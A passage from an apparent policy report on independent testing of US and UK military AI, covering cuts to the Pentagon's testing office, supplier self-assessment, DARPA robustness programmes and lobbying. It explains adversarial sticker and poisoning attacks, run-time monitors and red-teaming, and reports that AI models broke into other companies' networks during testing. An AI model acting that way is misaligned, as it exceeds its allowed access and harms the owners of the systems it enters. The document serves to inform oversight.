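The Army's augmented-reality headset shows that a buyer can also be at fault. It displays information over a soldier's view, and recent prototypes use AI to detect and classify objects. In 2021 the Army gave Microsoft a contract worth up to $22 billion for the headset. The next year, the Pentagon's inspector general found that programme officials had not defined basic measures of whether soldiers would be comfortable using it. At a 2023 hearing, Representative Robert Wittman disclosed that the headset had "left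 the majority of soldiers reporting at least one physical impairment".

The Army had spent about $1.5 billion by then. Anduril took over as lead contractor in 2025, and in March 2026 Toh and Ayoub found that the Army had still not selected an effective prototype. Trials with soldiers revealed the harm, but the Army could have decided at the start how much nausea or eye strain was too much, since independent testing can't make up for a buyer's failure to decide what to measure.

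In a September 2025 memo, Army staff described "critical deficiencies" in a battlefield communications system from Palantir, Anduril, Microsoft and other contractors. The deficiencies left the system open to insider threats and outside attack. The staff attributed them to its "black box" design, which kept the Army from controlling what users could see or do. The Army says it dealt with the problems immediately. Government staff found these faults even though they could not see fully inside the product, which is a good argument for continuing to employ them.

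### The supplier worksheets

The Defense Innovation Unit published its supplier worksheets in November 2021 to put the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI into practice. Vendors, program managers and military customers answered questions during planning, development and deployment. Eleven vendors tried the worksheets in 2022.

The Defense Innovation Unit's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence 2022 in Review* is less critical of the vendors than Toh and Ayoub's summary of it. The unit found that "in a number of instances" vendors' initial answers were too short to show whether a project complied. One vendor did not want to explain how it checked for bias because the answer might reveal something about its algorithm. The unit settled the vendor's concerns by promising confidentiality and explaining that it wanted to know which measurements the company used and did not need its source code.

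The unit was more critical of the Pentagon. It found that "in many cases" the department depended on vendors to "self-monitor" after deployment. Military customers rarely set aside money for this monitoring. The unit knew of no case in which defence staff had audited an AI system already in use. Most vendors that reached the deployment stage were slow or reluctant to share their plans for running and updating their models unless the government specifically required it.

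The unit counted the worksheet process as successful if it brought problems to light, even if nobody had fixed them yet, so the worksheets were not a test in the usual sense. The unit wanted vendors to feel able to admit weaknesses without legal or contractual consequences, which may well have made them more candid. But a vendor could complete every worksheet properly and still deliver an unreliable product.

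The unit also noticed that companies with a good understanding of responsible AI tended to perform better overall. Eleven vendors are too few to prove much, but the finding suggests that asking for evidence doesn't necessarily drive away the best suppliers. The unit wanted the work included in each project's initial terms so that companies could plan and charge for it. In 2025 it removed the guidelines from its website, and Toh and Ayoub could not find out whether anyone still followed them.

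### Cuts to the testing office

On May 27, 2025, Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), also gave officials seven days to end the contracts that supplied the office with extra staff. He wrote that an internal review had found redundant work that the law did not require and that slowed weapons delivery. He expected to save more than $300 million a year.

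Many accounts say that Hegseth halved the Pentagon's testing-oversight office. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon's testing-oversight office* (2025) put the original staff at 94, so the reduced total of 45 is about half. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) counts only civilian posts. It lists 126 before the cut, 106 of them filled, which means that about three-quarters of the civilian posts were cut.

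The office has since recovered a little. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied the cuts in the first half of 2026. The appendix to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists these authorised civilian posts, with a lower starting total than the one Breaking Defense reported:

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
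| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **89** | **30** | **45** |

Cyber assessment had nearly returned to its old size by January, while land warfare had regained only one of the 15 posts it lost.

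The number of programmes on the office's oversight list also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. The cuts do not explain all of the drop. According to Breaking Defense, some programmes left the list because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, and others because officials decided they no longer needed oversight.

The remaining staff told GAO that they had to cover more programmes, or programmes in fields they did not know well. They thought troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. They also lost normal access to test data for about two months, because Hegseth's order interrupted a contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit that manages the Pentagon's raw test data. GAO raised the possibility of the Pentagon running its own data repository.

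New technology often reaches troops through the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route that skips some of the usual steps. In fiscal 2024 the office received $10.6 million specifically to monitor more of these programmes. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reported that only 15 were on its list by February 2026, out of a total GAO put at roughly 110. Staff told GAO they worried that the armed services could use this route to avoid some operational and live-fire tests.

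At the time of the cuts, former officials told Defense One that DOT&E's second opinions might get worse but that safety might not suffer, because the armed services would still run the tests. GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes. Its evidence of greater risk came largely from the remaining staff, who had reason to object to the cuts but also knew the work best. DOT&E says it has kept its "objectivity and independence".

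The former officials are right that the trials continue. But Congress created the office to check the services' own accounts, and weaker review by the office means relying more on those accounts.

Outsiders can also see less of the office's work. On July 30, 2026, the office removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports from its website. The Pentagon called this a "proactive measure" for operational security, according to POGO, a watchdog group that has published its own copies. As of August 17, the files were still on the Pentagon's site for anyone who knew the addresses. By law, the office must give Congress an unclassified version of its annual report.

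*Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported that Senator Warren and Representative Donald Norcross demanded an explanation. In their letter (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026), they argued that the Pentagon was not meeting a new legal duty to request enough money for the office. They also asked Hegseth whether defence industry representatives had helped choose which programmes to take off the oversight list.

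Suppliers gain if fewer officials examine their products, but Hegseth's memo refers only to internal reviews. If companies helped to remove their own programmes from the list, critics would have the evidence of deliberate action that Carpenter and Moss require for a claim of regulatory capture.

### From "ensure" to "sufficient confidence"

In 2023, the Pentagon changed the wording of its testing standard for autonomous weapons. The first version of Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), required testing and training to "ensure" that these weapons worked as expected against realistic enemies and were robust enough to minimise dangerous failures. The rewritten version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires the same measures to "provide sufficient confidence" of this. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted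 the first version, called this "a softer requirement" but stressed that the central phrase on human judgment had not changed (Scharre, 2023).

The new wording more accurately reflects what testing can do. No number of correct answers in trials, even 30,000, can ensure that a drone will never mistake a bus for a troop carrier. But "sufficient" has little meaning until somebody chooses an error rate and a level of confidence. Toh and Ayoub point out that the directive does not specify how a program should meet the standard. The 2012 version did not give a number either.

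Other parts of the 2023 text are as strict as before or stricter:

- Testers must assume that the enemy will take "realistic and practicable countermeasures".
- The armed services must test autonomous weapons appropriately whichever purchasing route they use, including the fast ones.
- The services must test later changes to a weapon, as the 2012 version also required, and monitor for changes that call for new tests.
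- The undersecretary for research and engineering must oversee work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability".

The last of these duties could produce the kind of number Khlaaf and Myers West want, but the Pentagon would set it for itself.

The directive therefore gives suppliers no obvious way to skip testing. Enforcement is more of a concern, because DOT&E approves operational test plans only for major programmes and others it chooses to oversee. When its oversight list shrinks, fewer autonomous weapons get that outside check. The directive also leaves out AI that is not part of a weapon system, so it probably would not cover a language model that summarises intelligence reports, even if a commander later used the summary to choose a target.

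The Pentagon's policy office was responsible for the directive, and the softer verb alone is not evidence that a supplier asked for it. President Trump's June 2026 order to update the directive gives officials a chance to define "sufficient confidence" or weaken the standard further.

### Companies that both sell and test

Scale AI sells data labelling and language-model products to the armed forces. The Pentagon has also relied on the company to develop a framework for testing language models in military use. Toh and Ayoub see this as a sign that the department defers to industry on how to judge the risks. For the civilian government, Scale built the DualChem chemistry test with CAISI.

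A company in this position could design a test that suits its own products, perhaps without meaning to. If its engineers are good at sorting documents, they may write many questions about sorting documents and few about what happens when an enemy plants a false one. The company may also hesitate to embarrass AI developers that buy its data. Meta, which trains its own models, bought 49 per cent of Scale in June 2025, so Scale may have to assess its part-owner's competitors.

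Still, Scale published DualChem results that must have been unwelcome to developers. Writing a test also gives a company less control than running it and deciding who passes. Officials can reduce the risk by adding their own questions, keeping some of them secret from every vendor, and marking the answers themselves.

Faculty, a British AI company, has a similar mix of work. It has worked for Britain's AI safety institute and has defence clients. These roles would conflict if Faculty had to assess a model that it was also building into a product for the armed forces, but they need not conflict if the institute's work concerns general models and the defence work does not depend on them.

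American law partly protects the independence of testing. For major weapons programmes, a long-standing statute bars employees of the company that made a system from helping conduct its operational test, except in roles they would also have in combat. It also restricts DOT&E's use of advisers who helped develop the system. Federal purchasing rules have called for safeguards when a contractor would evaluate its own products or a competitor's.

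But a framework for testing language models is not an operational test of a weapon, and "other transaction" agreements are exempt from most purchasing rules. A company that both sells and tests AI could therefore avoid the protections in operational testing and purchasing rules. It is unclear what safeguards applied to Scale's evaluation work.

Some industry leaders have urged the Pentagon to let "more mature vendors" certify that their own software has been tested enough, according to Toh and Ayoub, who compare this with Boeing's approval of its own work before the 737 MAX crashes. The comparison is fair, and the military proposal is riskier in one respect. Boeing's designated employees represented a separate regulator that could refuse to certify the aircraft, whereas the Pentagon is also the customer and may be in a hurry.

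### Britain's mixed record

Britain is often more open than the United States about needing outside help. Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 people from government and industry about assurance, the evidence that an AI system will behave acceptably. They wrote the study, *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, for a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, with support from Imperial College London.

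Their interviewees credited the armed forces with "pockets of excellence" in assessing the safety and performance of technology in general, but called defence assurance of AI "nascent" and "not mature". They viewed intelligence agencies more favourably, and one interviewee thought national security organisations generally did this work well. GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, has published a tool called Bailo, which stores models with written descriptions of each. One reviewer checks a model's technical side and another checks whether it complies with policy. This evidence is modest because there were so few interviews and officials were partly judging their own side's work.

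The intelligence agencies mostly do their own AI assurance. They began using AI early, when few companies offered assurance, and they had skilled staff. Karner and colleagues found that the agencies had the most mature practice and relied least on outside firms, which counts against the argument that government can't manage without such firms. But the armed forces are much larger and short of AI specialists, and several interviewees called outside providers "critical" to defence. QinetiQ, a defence company, runs testing and evaluation at 16 Ministry of Defence sites.

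Officials who hire an outside tester can struggle to tell a good firm from a bad one, because there is no established certification for AI assurance firms. Secrecy also limits the choice to companies with the right clearances. A small firm on short contracts may depend heavily on a few customers, and might be reluctant to fail a product that one of them is eager to use.

Some interviewees complained that vendors were effectively evaluating their own products. One described a better arrangement, in which the government sets the criteria and thresholds, vendors test their products against them, and the government then checks the results itself or pays a third party to do so. Vendors would still contribute their tools and knowledge.

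### What an independent test would need

For the drone software, the army would have to choose the acceptable error rate before anyone saw the results. Otherwise, an official under pressure could look at a score of 97 per cent and decide that it was enough. The army would also need test pictures that the supplier had never seen. A supplier that has the test pictures can train its model on them, and the model may then do very well in the test but badly over a new town.

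Testers need the exact version that troops will use, connected to the same cameras, radios and third-party software. They also need the logs and enough access to the model to investigate mistakes. The supplier's engineers should be present to explain how the product works, since an outsider may misread a fault or overlook a dangerous setting. But the engineers should not choose the test conditions or decide which failures are reported.

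The testers' pay and promotion should not depend on the supplier or on the office that wants to buy the product. A government laboratory could meet this condition, as could a private company with no stake in the sale. The testers also need to be able to report a failure directly to someone who can delay the product.

Updates make this testing harder to keep up. Khlaaf told DefenseScoop that testing and risk assessment usually take much longer than the Pentagon took over its 2025 frontier contracts, and Hegseth now wants new models in use within 30 days of release. Testers can automatically rerun a fixed set of pictures after each update, which would catch many new faults within hours. An update that could change how the drone behaves around people or other machines would need another field trial. For a system that helps choose targets, holding that trial would be worth missing the 30-day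 goal.

Publishing the results is risky because an enemy could exploit a list of the conditions in which the software fails. The Pentagon could instead publish whether a system met its requirement and who tested it, and give the details to Congress in secret.

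## Has defence money changed what safety research is done?

Independent testers also need methods, and the Pentagon has spent years paying companies and universities to develop them. The best-documented programmes belong to the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds early-stage military research. By March 2024 about 70 per cent of its programmes involved AI, machine learning or autonomy, and one campaign alone had put more than $2 billion into AI since 2018, according to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024). Most of that money was not for safety. These six programmes come closest to it:

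| Programme | Question |
|---|---|
| Assured Autonomy | Can engineers keep showing that a vehicle with learned software is safe, before and during use? |
| GARD (Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception) | Can a model resist whole classes of deliberately misleading inputs? |
| ANSR (Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning) | Does combining neural networks with explicit reasoning make AI easier to trust? |
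| AIQ (Artificial Intelligence Quantified) | Can mathematics guarantee what a generative model will and won't do? |
| ASIMOV | How could anyone measure whether an autonomous weapon follows military ethical standards? |
| SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) | How easily could an enemy attack the AI in military vehicles and aircraft? |

### Vehicles that check themselves

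DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme aimed at "continual assurance". DOT&E's *Assured Autonomy* (2022) explains that, while designing a system, engineers make a provisional case that it is safe, then keep monitoring and updating that case while the system operates. DARPA spent $15.7 million on the programme in fiscal 2018, budgeted $17.5 million for 2019 and requested $25.6 million for 2020.

Boeing, Northrop Grumman and an Army vehicle centre led the evaluations, while universities and research companies developed most of the tools. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) describes the first 18 months. The University of California, Berkeley, Collins Aerospace and SGT worked with Boeing on a small aircraft that taxied by itself, steered around an obstacle and stopped when something obscured its camera. HRL Laboratories tested software on an Army off-road vehicle.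 Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania worked with Northrop Grumman on an undersea vehicle that inspected a structure on the seabed without a map.

The taxiing aircraft used the kind of run-time monitor that aerospace engineers also propose for AI pilots. A neural network estimated the position of the centreline from camera images, and simpler programs checked its output and the aircraft's position. In its slides on the project, *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020), Collins Aerospace asked whether engineers can always write a monitor and a backup that are easier to verify than the network. They can for taxiing, because the edge of a taxiway is a simple limit. It is much harder for target recognition, because a program that could reliably catch the network's mistakes would have to recognise tanks itself.

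DARPA said the tools needed more work before real-world use. But the people involved also work on civil rules. Darren Cofer, who led the Collins team, had served on the committee that wrote DO-178C, the civil software standard, according to his speaker biography in *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems*. That standard is older than Assured Autonomy, so in this case civil aviation supplied expertise to defence research.

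### A guarantee against stickers

An enemy can sometimes fool image-recognition software with a specially designed sticker. Matt Turek, a DARPA official, told DefenseScoop that one might make software mistake a tank for a school bus. When DARPA invited proposals in *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), most defences worked only against particular attacks, and attackers soon found ways around them. The agency wanted defences against whole categories of attack, including stickers and poisoned training data.

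*(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020), which GARD helped fund, offers a mathematical guarantee against stickers up to a chosen size. The software classifies one narrow vertical strip of the picture at a time, with the rest hidden, and combines the results by vote.

In a picture 32 pixels wide, a strip 4 pixels wide can start at any of the 32 columns, wrapping around at the edge, so there are 32 votes. A sticker 5 pixels wide can touch at most 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 strips, so it can't affect the other 24 votes. If the count is 26 for "tank" and 6 for "bus", the sticker can switch at most eight votes, and "tank" still wins by 18 to 14. The sticker can't change the result if the lead is more than twice the number of strips it can touch, which here means more than 16 votes.

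The guarantee holds for every sticker of that size, wherever it is placed and whatever is printed on it, so nobody has to guess what an attacker will invent. On a standard set of small photographs, the method guaranteed the right answer for about 58 per cent of pictures against a sticker of 5 by 5 pixels, compared with about 30 per cent for an earlier method. It got about 84 per cent right when there was no attack.

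The guarantee has limits that matter to an army. It doesn't cover a larger sticker, or several stickers in different places. It also shows only that a sticker can't change the software's answer, not that the answer is right, so it can hold even when the software mistakes a bus for a tank.

*Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020), another GARD-funded paper, deals with small changes spread across the whole picture. The software classifies many copies of the picture, each with random noise added, and averages the results. It can then calculate a level below which its average confidence won't fall after any change up to a certain size. This is useful if an operator acts only on identifications above, say, 80 per cent confidence.

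DARPA planned GARD as a four-year programme and requested $10 million for it in fiscal 2024, as it was ending. Intel was prime contractor for a team with Georgia Tech, an effort Intel called "multimillion-dollar". DARPA's *GARD* credits Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google Research with tools that anyone can use. The tools include Armory, a testbed that runs defences against known attacks, and a set of pictures for studying stickers in real scenes. DARPA also gave some of GARD's tools to the CDAO, the office that buys AI for the Pentagon.

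GARD had stronger protection against conflicts of interest than much of the military testing that suppliers take part in, because an organisation that DARPA chose to build defences could not also work on the evaluation.

### Predicting what a model will do

DARPA's *AIQ* deals with the generative models that the Pentagon now buys. It compares current tests to the quizzes people take and warns that a model may answer differently if someone rewords the question. A model could therefore score well in a trial and still fail when an analyst words the same request differently.

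The call for proposals, DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified* (2024), divides the problem into three levels:

- **Specific problems:** researchers use a model's results on some questions to predict its results on similar ones.
- **Classes of problems:** they predict how it will do on a whole type of task, or on a combination of tasks. For example, a model that can read a map and add up distances may or may not be able to plan a route.
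- **Natural classes:** they work out which design of model suits a type of task, in some cases before anyone trains it.

The agency suggests mathematical tools such as Lipschitz continuity, which means that a model's output never changes by more than a fixed multiple of the change in its input.

This lets a tester draw conclusions about inputs nobody has tried. For example, drone software might give a picture of a bus a score of 0.9 for "bus" and accept anything above 0.5. If the score can change by no more than 0.02 for each 1 per cent change in brightness, it must stay at 0.7 or above for any change up to 10 per cent. At 20 per cent it could fall to 0.5, so acceptance is no longer guaranteed.

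Finding a useful value of L is hard. For a large network, the provable limit may be so loose that the guarantee covers only trivial changes. Language is harder still, because it is not obvious how to measure the distance between two texts. "Strike the bridge" and "don't strike the bridge" are nearly identical in wording but have opposite meanings.

AIQ's first-level target is to predict test results to within 5 per cent. Researchers can check this by hiding some of a model's answers, predicting its score on them from the rest, and comparing the prediction with the true score. If the true score is 80 per cent, a prediction between 76 and 84 per cent meets the target. The target measures how well testers understand a model rather than how reliable it is, because a correct prediction that a model will fail half the time also meets it.

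A 5 per cent margin is also far too wide for rare, deadly mistakes. If software correctly identifies 99.99 per cent of buses, a prediction that it would identify 95 per cent would meet the target, even though that implies one mistake in 20 when the real rate is one in 10,000.

AIQ separates the people who make predictions from those who check them, as GARD did. Kitware, a software company, won a $3.7 million contract to check the predictions. Kitware says in *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) that its toolkit, MAGNET, will compare the mathematicians' predictions with results from full-scale models. The call for proposals required tests on open models such as Llama. The results may not apply to the closed models on the Pentagon's classified networks, which outside researchers can't inspect in the same way.

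The programme has started to produce papers, including *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026), on predicting benchmark results from incomplete records. But Shafto wrote in *Combining theory and benchmarks*, the abstract of a 2026 conference talk about the programme, that after a year of work there was still "essentially no way to guarantee or even predict performance in deployment". Hegseth's 30-day target for putting new models into use applies regardless of how far this research has progressed.

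### Attacks outside the laboratory

Researchers usually attack AI in controlled conditions, with access to the model's inner workings. An enemy would have to do it from a distance, in bad weather, against a moving vehicle. DARPA's *SABER* states that nobody had practically demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, so the security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown". This means that after four years of GARD, military planners didn't know whether its defences were solving an urgent problem or a minor one.

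DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes SABER, a 24-month programme to set up a team that attacks AI-controlled ground vehicles and aircraft in realistic exercises. The team will combine physical tricks such as stickers with hacking and electronic warfare. This is red-teaming in its original sense, which Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI developers of diluting.

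BAE Systems, a large British defence manufacturer, won a $3.9 million SABER contract in February 2026, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026). The company knows a great deal about electronic warfare, but it also sells military equipment, so DARPA would need to keep it from assessing its own products or those of its competitors.

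### Paying developers for advice on risk

DARPA's open programmes publish methods that other researchers can check. The Pentagon's July 2025 contracts with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, which The Intercept obtained, also paid for the developers' private forecasts of the risks of their upcoming models. These forecasts are much harder to check.

Under the contracts, the companies could receive datasets for testing models on military tasks, and briefings on operations and threats "to inform development / release of technologies". In return, they would brief the Pentagon on their models' performance and where the technology was heading. The Pentagon hoped this would lead to "iterative refinement" of the models for work such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

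Tests and other material from the Pentagon could affect research inside the companies more than any grant. A developer that receives a test for sorting intelligence reports will probably try to improve its model's score. The contracts list what the companies could receive, but they don't show what the Pentagon sent or whether any company changed a model as a result. Later versions of the contracts added more work, but the government redacted the descriptions.

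Besides the conflict of interest, Khlaaf objects to the loss of public control. She told The Intercept that it is a "subversion of democratic processes" when AI companies judge risks with "life-or-death consequences", and that independent assessment would serve the public better. She also doubted that the companies were competent to judge these risks, because OpenAI and Anthropic had recently disclosed that their models broke into other companies' networks during testing.

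The break-ins are a good reason to want outside checks, but they support her case less clearly than she suggests. The public learned of them because the companies reported them, so developers do sometimes disclose damaging facts about their own products. The break-ins also look like an early example of the loss of control that Khlaaf and Myers West have called speculative.

The Pentagon also has a practical reason to ask developers for forecasts, since nobody else knows much about a model still in training. These forecasts would be more useful if an independent team with access to the same model made its own, and the Pentagon later compared both with what happened.

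### From "safety" to "security"

In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Four months later the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), from the Center for AI Policy, an American campaign group, explains that "safety" usually covers any kind of harm, while "security" implies that somebody is trying to cause it.

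The British institute said it would focus on harms with a clear perpetrator, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. It ruled out work on bias and freedom of speech. The campaigners compared studying only misuse to checking an aeroplane's pilot but not the aeroplane. They were less worried about bias than about AI malfunctioning without an attacker, in a power grid or on a battlefield.

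This warning was reasonable, but the institute kept working on unintended behaviour under its new name. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI systems under control. The institute did drop bias from its work.

The American change was less tidy. CAISI gained a stronger commercial purpose, while its testing for biological, chemical and cyber risks continued.

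The Center for AI Policy names no company as having influenced either decision. It attributes the British change to governments treating AI as a form of national power and to political arguments over what "safety" includes. In the United States, a new president had taken office in January with a different view of AI regulation. The new direction suited many suppliers, as did the later changes to CAISI's consortium. That gave them a motive to influence the decisions but doesn't prove that they did, and the governments had sufficient reasons of their own.

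### What civil research gained and may have lost

Civilian researchers gained tools and money. GARD's software is public, and AIQ's call for proposals strongly encourages open-source licences. Companies have little reason to fund some of this work. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), which describes a research plan DARPA developed with the civilian National Science Foundation (NSF), argues that industry neglects many national security problems because they have no immediate commercial use.

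DARPA often followed a direction that civil researchers had already chosen. Those researchers had shown by 2014 that an attacker could fool AI by altering its inputs, five years before DARPA called for proposals for its GARD programme. GARD's Armory testbed relies on a library of attacks and defences that, as DARPA (2021) acknowledged, began outside the programme as a way for academics to share work. GARD then paid to improve the library.

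DARPA's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2019) covers one part of the agency's AI research. Two programmes in that part, Assured Autonomy and Explainable AI, dealt mainly with trust. Explainable AI tried to make models give reasons for their conclusions. The two programmes received $33 million in fiscal 2018, or 48 per cent of the money for that part. For fiscal 2020 DARPA requested $52 million for them, but this was only 32 per cent of the total request for that part, because the agency also wanted to start several other programmes.

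The sums are still large by civil standards. GARD's $10 million request for its last year equalled CAISI's whole annual budget. This gives researchers who want to study how models fail a reason to choose a version of the question that interests the military.

It is hard to show that defence money led any researcher to change subject. Both GARD papers on smoothing and *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), an AIQ-funded study of language models' reliability, acknowledge the same NSF award. Awards of that type go to a single early-career researcher, which suggests that one person's work moved from image attacks to language models, as DARPA's programmes did. But the whole field made that move when chatbots became popular. *Same Question, Different Answers* also lists nine awards, five of them military, three from the NSF and one from Meta, so its choice of subject can't be credited to any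 one funder.

Budgets and acknowledgements can't show what researchers would have studied without the money. A study could measure this by comparing researchers who narrowly won DARPA funding with those who narrowly missed it, and counting what each group published before and after the decision. It would need the list of rejected proposals, which DARPA holds.

The research that may have lost out is mostly on subjects the military has less reason to fund. None of the six programmes is mainly about bias. Work on robustness can protect civilians, since software that reliably distinguishes a bus from a troop carrier is less likely to get bus passengers killed. But it doesn't cover whether the army chose a lawful target or took account of people nearby. ASIMOV comes closest to those questions, though it covers the machine's conduct and not the commander's.

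Research under DARPA has stayed more open than one might expect. GARD and AIQ were set up to share their work, though SABER will probably have to keep many of its results secret, because a list of successful attacks on vehicles about to enter service would help an enemy. The clearest retreat from openness was at a civilian body, CAISI, which had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press.

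## Has lobbying changed testing law and the reach of AI laws?

American companies have to disclose what they spend on lobbying, so the sums are easy to find, but it is much harder to show what the money achieved. Comparing drafts with final texts allows a closer look at two laws. The American defence act for fiscal 2026 changed the rules on testing and cost data, and the European Union's AI Act leaves out military systems.

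### What suppliers spend

Prime contractors still spend the most on lobbying, but defence technology firms' spending is growing faster. The first two columns below come from Toh and Ayoub. The last is each company's total divided by its defence revenue for fiscal 2025.

| Company | Lobbying in 2025 | Compared with 2020 | Lobbying per $1 million of defence revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | $11.7 million | Slightly lower | About $150 |
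| RTX | $10.6 million | Slightly lower | About $300 |
| Palantir | $4.4 million | About double | About $4,900 |
| Anduril | $1.7 million | About triple | About $1,900 |

Palantir spent more than 30 times as much on lobbying as Lockheed Martin, relative to defence revenue. This ratio overstates the difference because Palantir also has many civilian customers, the totals cover lobbying on every subject, and a company with 84 times the sales doesn't need 84 times as many lobbyists.

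Full-year totals for 2026 are not due until January, but AI companies' lobbying spending jumped in the third quarter. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) notes that the industry was facing criticism from both parties and the prospect of more regulation. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million in those three months, the most of any large technology company. That is more than Palantir spent in all of 2025.

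If the threat of regulation makes companies spend more on lobbying, a rise in spending just before a law changes is weak evidence that the lobbying caused the change. Disclosure forms don't resolve this, because companies have to list the bills they lobbied on but not which side they took.

Companies can also influence legislators in ways the totals leave out. Toh and Ayoub give the example of Leading the Future, a political committee that AI companies and their investors set up in August 2025 to campaign against candidates "looking to slow down AI deployment". Its backers include Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir. They modelled it on a cryptocurrency committee that spent heavily to defeat Senator Sherrod Brown, who had wanted stricter oversight of that industry. Legislators who remember Brown's defeat may avoid opposing AI companies even if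 no lobbyist contacts them.

Factories can have a similar effect. Prime contractors have long spread their manufacturing across many congressional districts, which gives legislators a local reason to support a weapon. Anduril, a Californian company, has opened plants in Mississippi and Georgia and plans others in Ohio and Rhode Island. Roger Wicker of Mississippi and Jack Reed of Rhode Island were the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee when it wrote the fiscal 2026 bill. Anduril may well have had ordinary business reasons for choosing those states.

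### Who moves between companies and government

Michael Obadal, the former Anduril senior director who became undersecretary of the Army, agreed to give up his remaining stock in the company and to stay out of most matters affecting its finances. These terms address the risk that he might steer a contract to Anduril and profit from it, but they may do less about general policy. If the Army decides to buy more drones from commercial suppliers, Anduril gains along with its competitors, and a recusal may not stop Obadal from working on that decision.

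Four technology executives joined the Army Reserve in 2025, in a detachment the Army created for them. One is Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer. The four take no part in the Army's contracts, but they advise soldiers on using AI to increase "lethality" and understand the battlefield. Sankar can therefore make his general case for AI from inside the Army, even if he never mentions a Palantir product.

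People also move from government to vendors. *Inside Palantir's Expanding Influence Operation* (2025), by the Tech Transparency Project, a group critical of large technology companies, found that Palantir had hired veterans of the White House, the Pentagon, the CIA and Congress. It also found that people regularly moved between Palantir and the Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into military operations.

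In November 2026, former senator Jon Tester, a Democrat who used to chair the Senate's defence spending subcommittee, told NPR that he had an advisory agreement with Palantir. EconoTimes' *Jon Tester Says He Has Palantir Advisory Deal* (2026) noted that his party was about to take control of Congress, where lawmakers had questioned the company's work on immigration.

These links give companies access. However, Obadal could not have influenced the main proposals for the fiscal 2026 defence act from his Army post, because they were public by August 2025 and the Senate did not confirm him until September. He can influence how the Army applies the final law.

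### From request to law in the 2026 defence act

Congress sets military policy each year through a defence authorisation act. Defence contractors had long complained that the purchasing rules were too bureaucratic. In August 2025 Gledhill warned in *How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* that the bill would weaken cost disclosures and testing requirements. Gledhill reported that the defence industry broadly supported the changes, and that technology companies were also calling for reforms to get new products to troops faster. However, the Aerospace Industries Association, which represents suppliers, had also wanted test ranges and independent checks for AI in defence systems.

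Many of the proposals came from two earlier bills, SPEED in the House and FoRGED in the Senate. *An Industry Guide to the FY2026 NDAA* (Field, 2025) compares the drafts with the final act and finds that many of the reforms survived in weaker form.

| Subject | In the drafts | In the final act |
|---|---|---|
| Cost data | Fewer mandatory disclosures | Certification starts at $10 million instead of $2.5 million |
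| Companies new to defence | Senate: treat them automatically as commercial vendors, with blanket exemptions | More exemptions, but not automatic commercial status |
| Testing | Looser requirements | Alternative routes for some software and fast-moving projects, and more oversight of some test programmes |
| Repair and technical data | Stronger rights for the government | Dropped |

The biggest clear change was to the rules on cost data. Under the Truth in Negotiations Act of 1962, a contractor facing too little competition has to certify that its cost and price data are accurate, and the government can seek a price adjustment if they are not. Congress passed the law after repeated revelations that contractors, mostly in defence, were overcharging. It originally applied to contracts above $100,000, or roughly $1.1 million in 2025 prices. The threshold rises to $10 million for contracts signed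 after June 30, 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*.

Suppose only one company can maintain the army's drone software, and it asks for $8 million. Under the old threshold, it would normally have had to certify figures such as its labour costs. Now the army may have to negotiate without them. A company could also split a larger job into contracts below the limit. TransDigm, which makes spare parts, avoided certification on 95 per cent of its contracts between 2017 and 2019 and made $20.8 million in excess profits, according to Toh and Ayoub.

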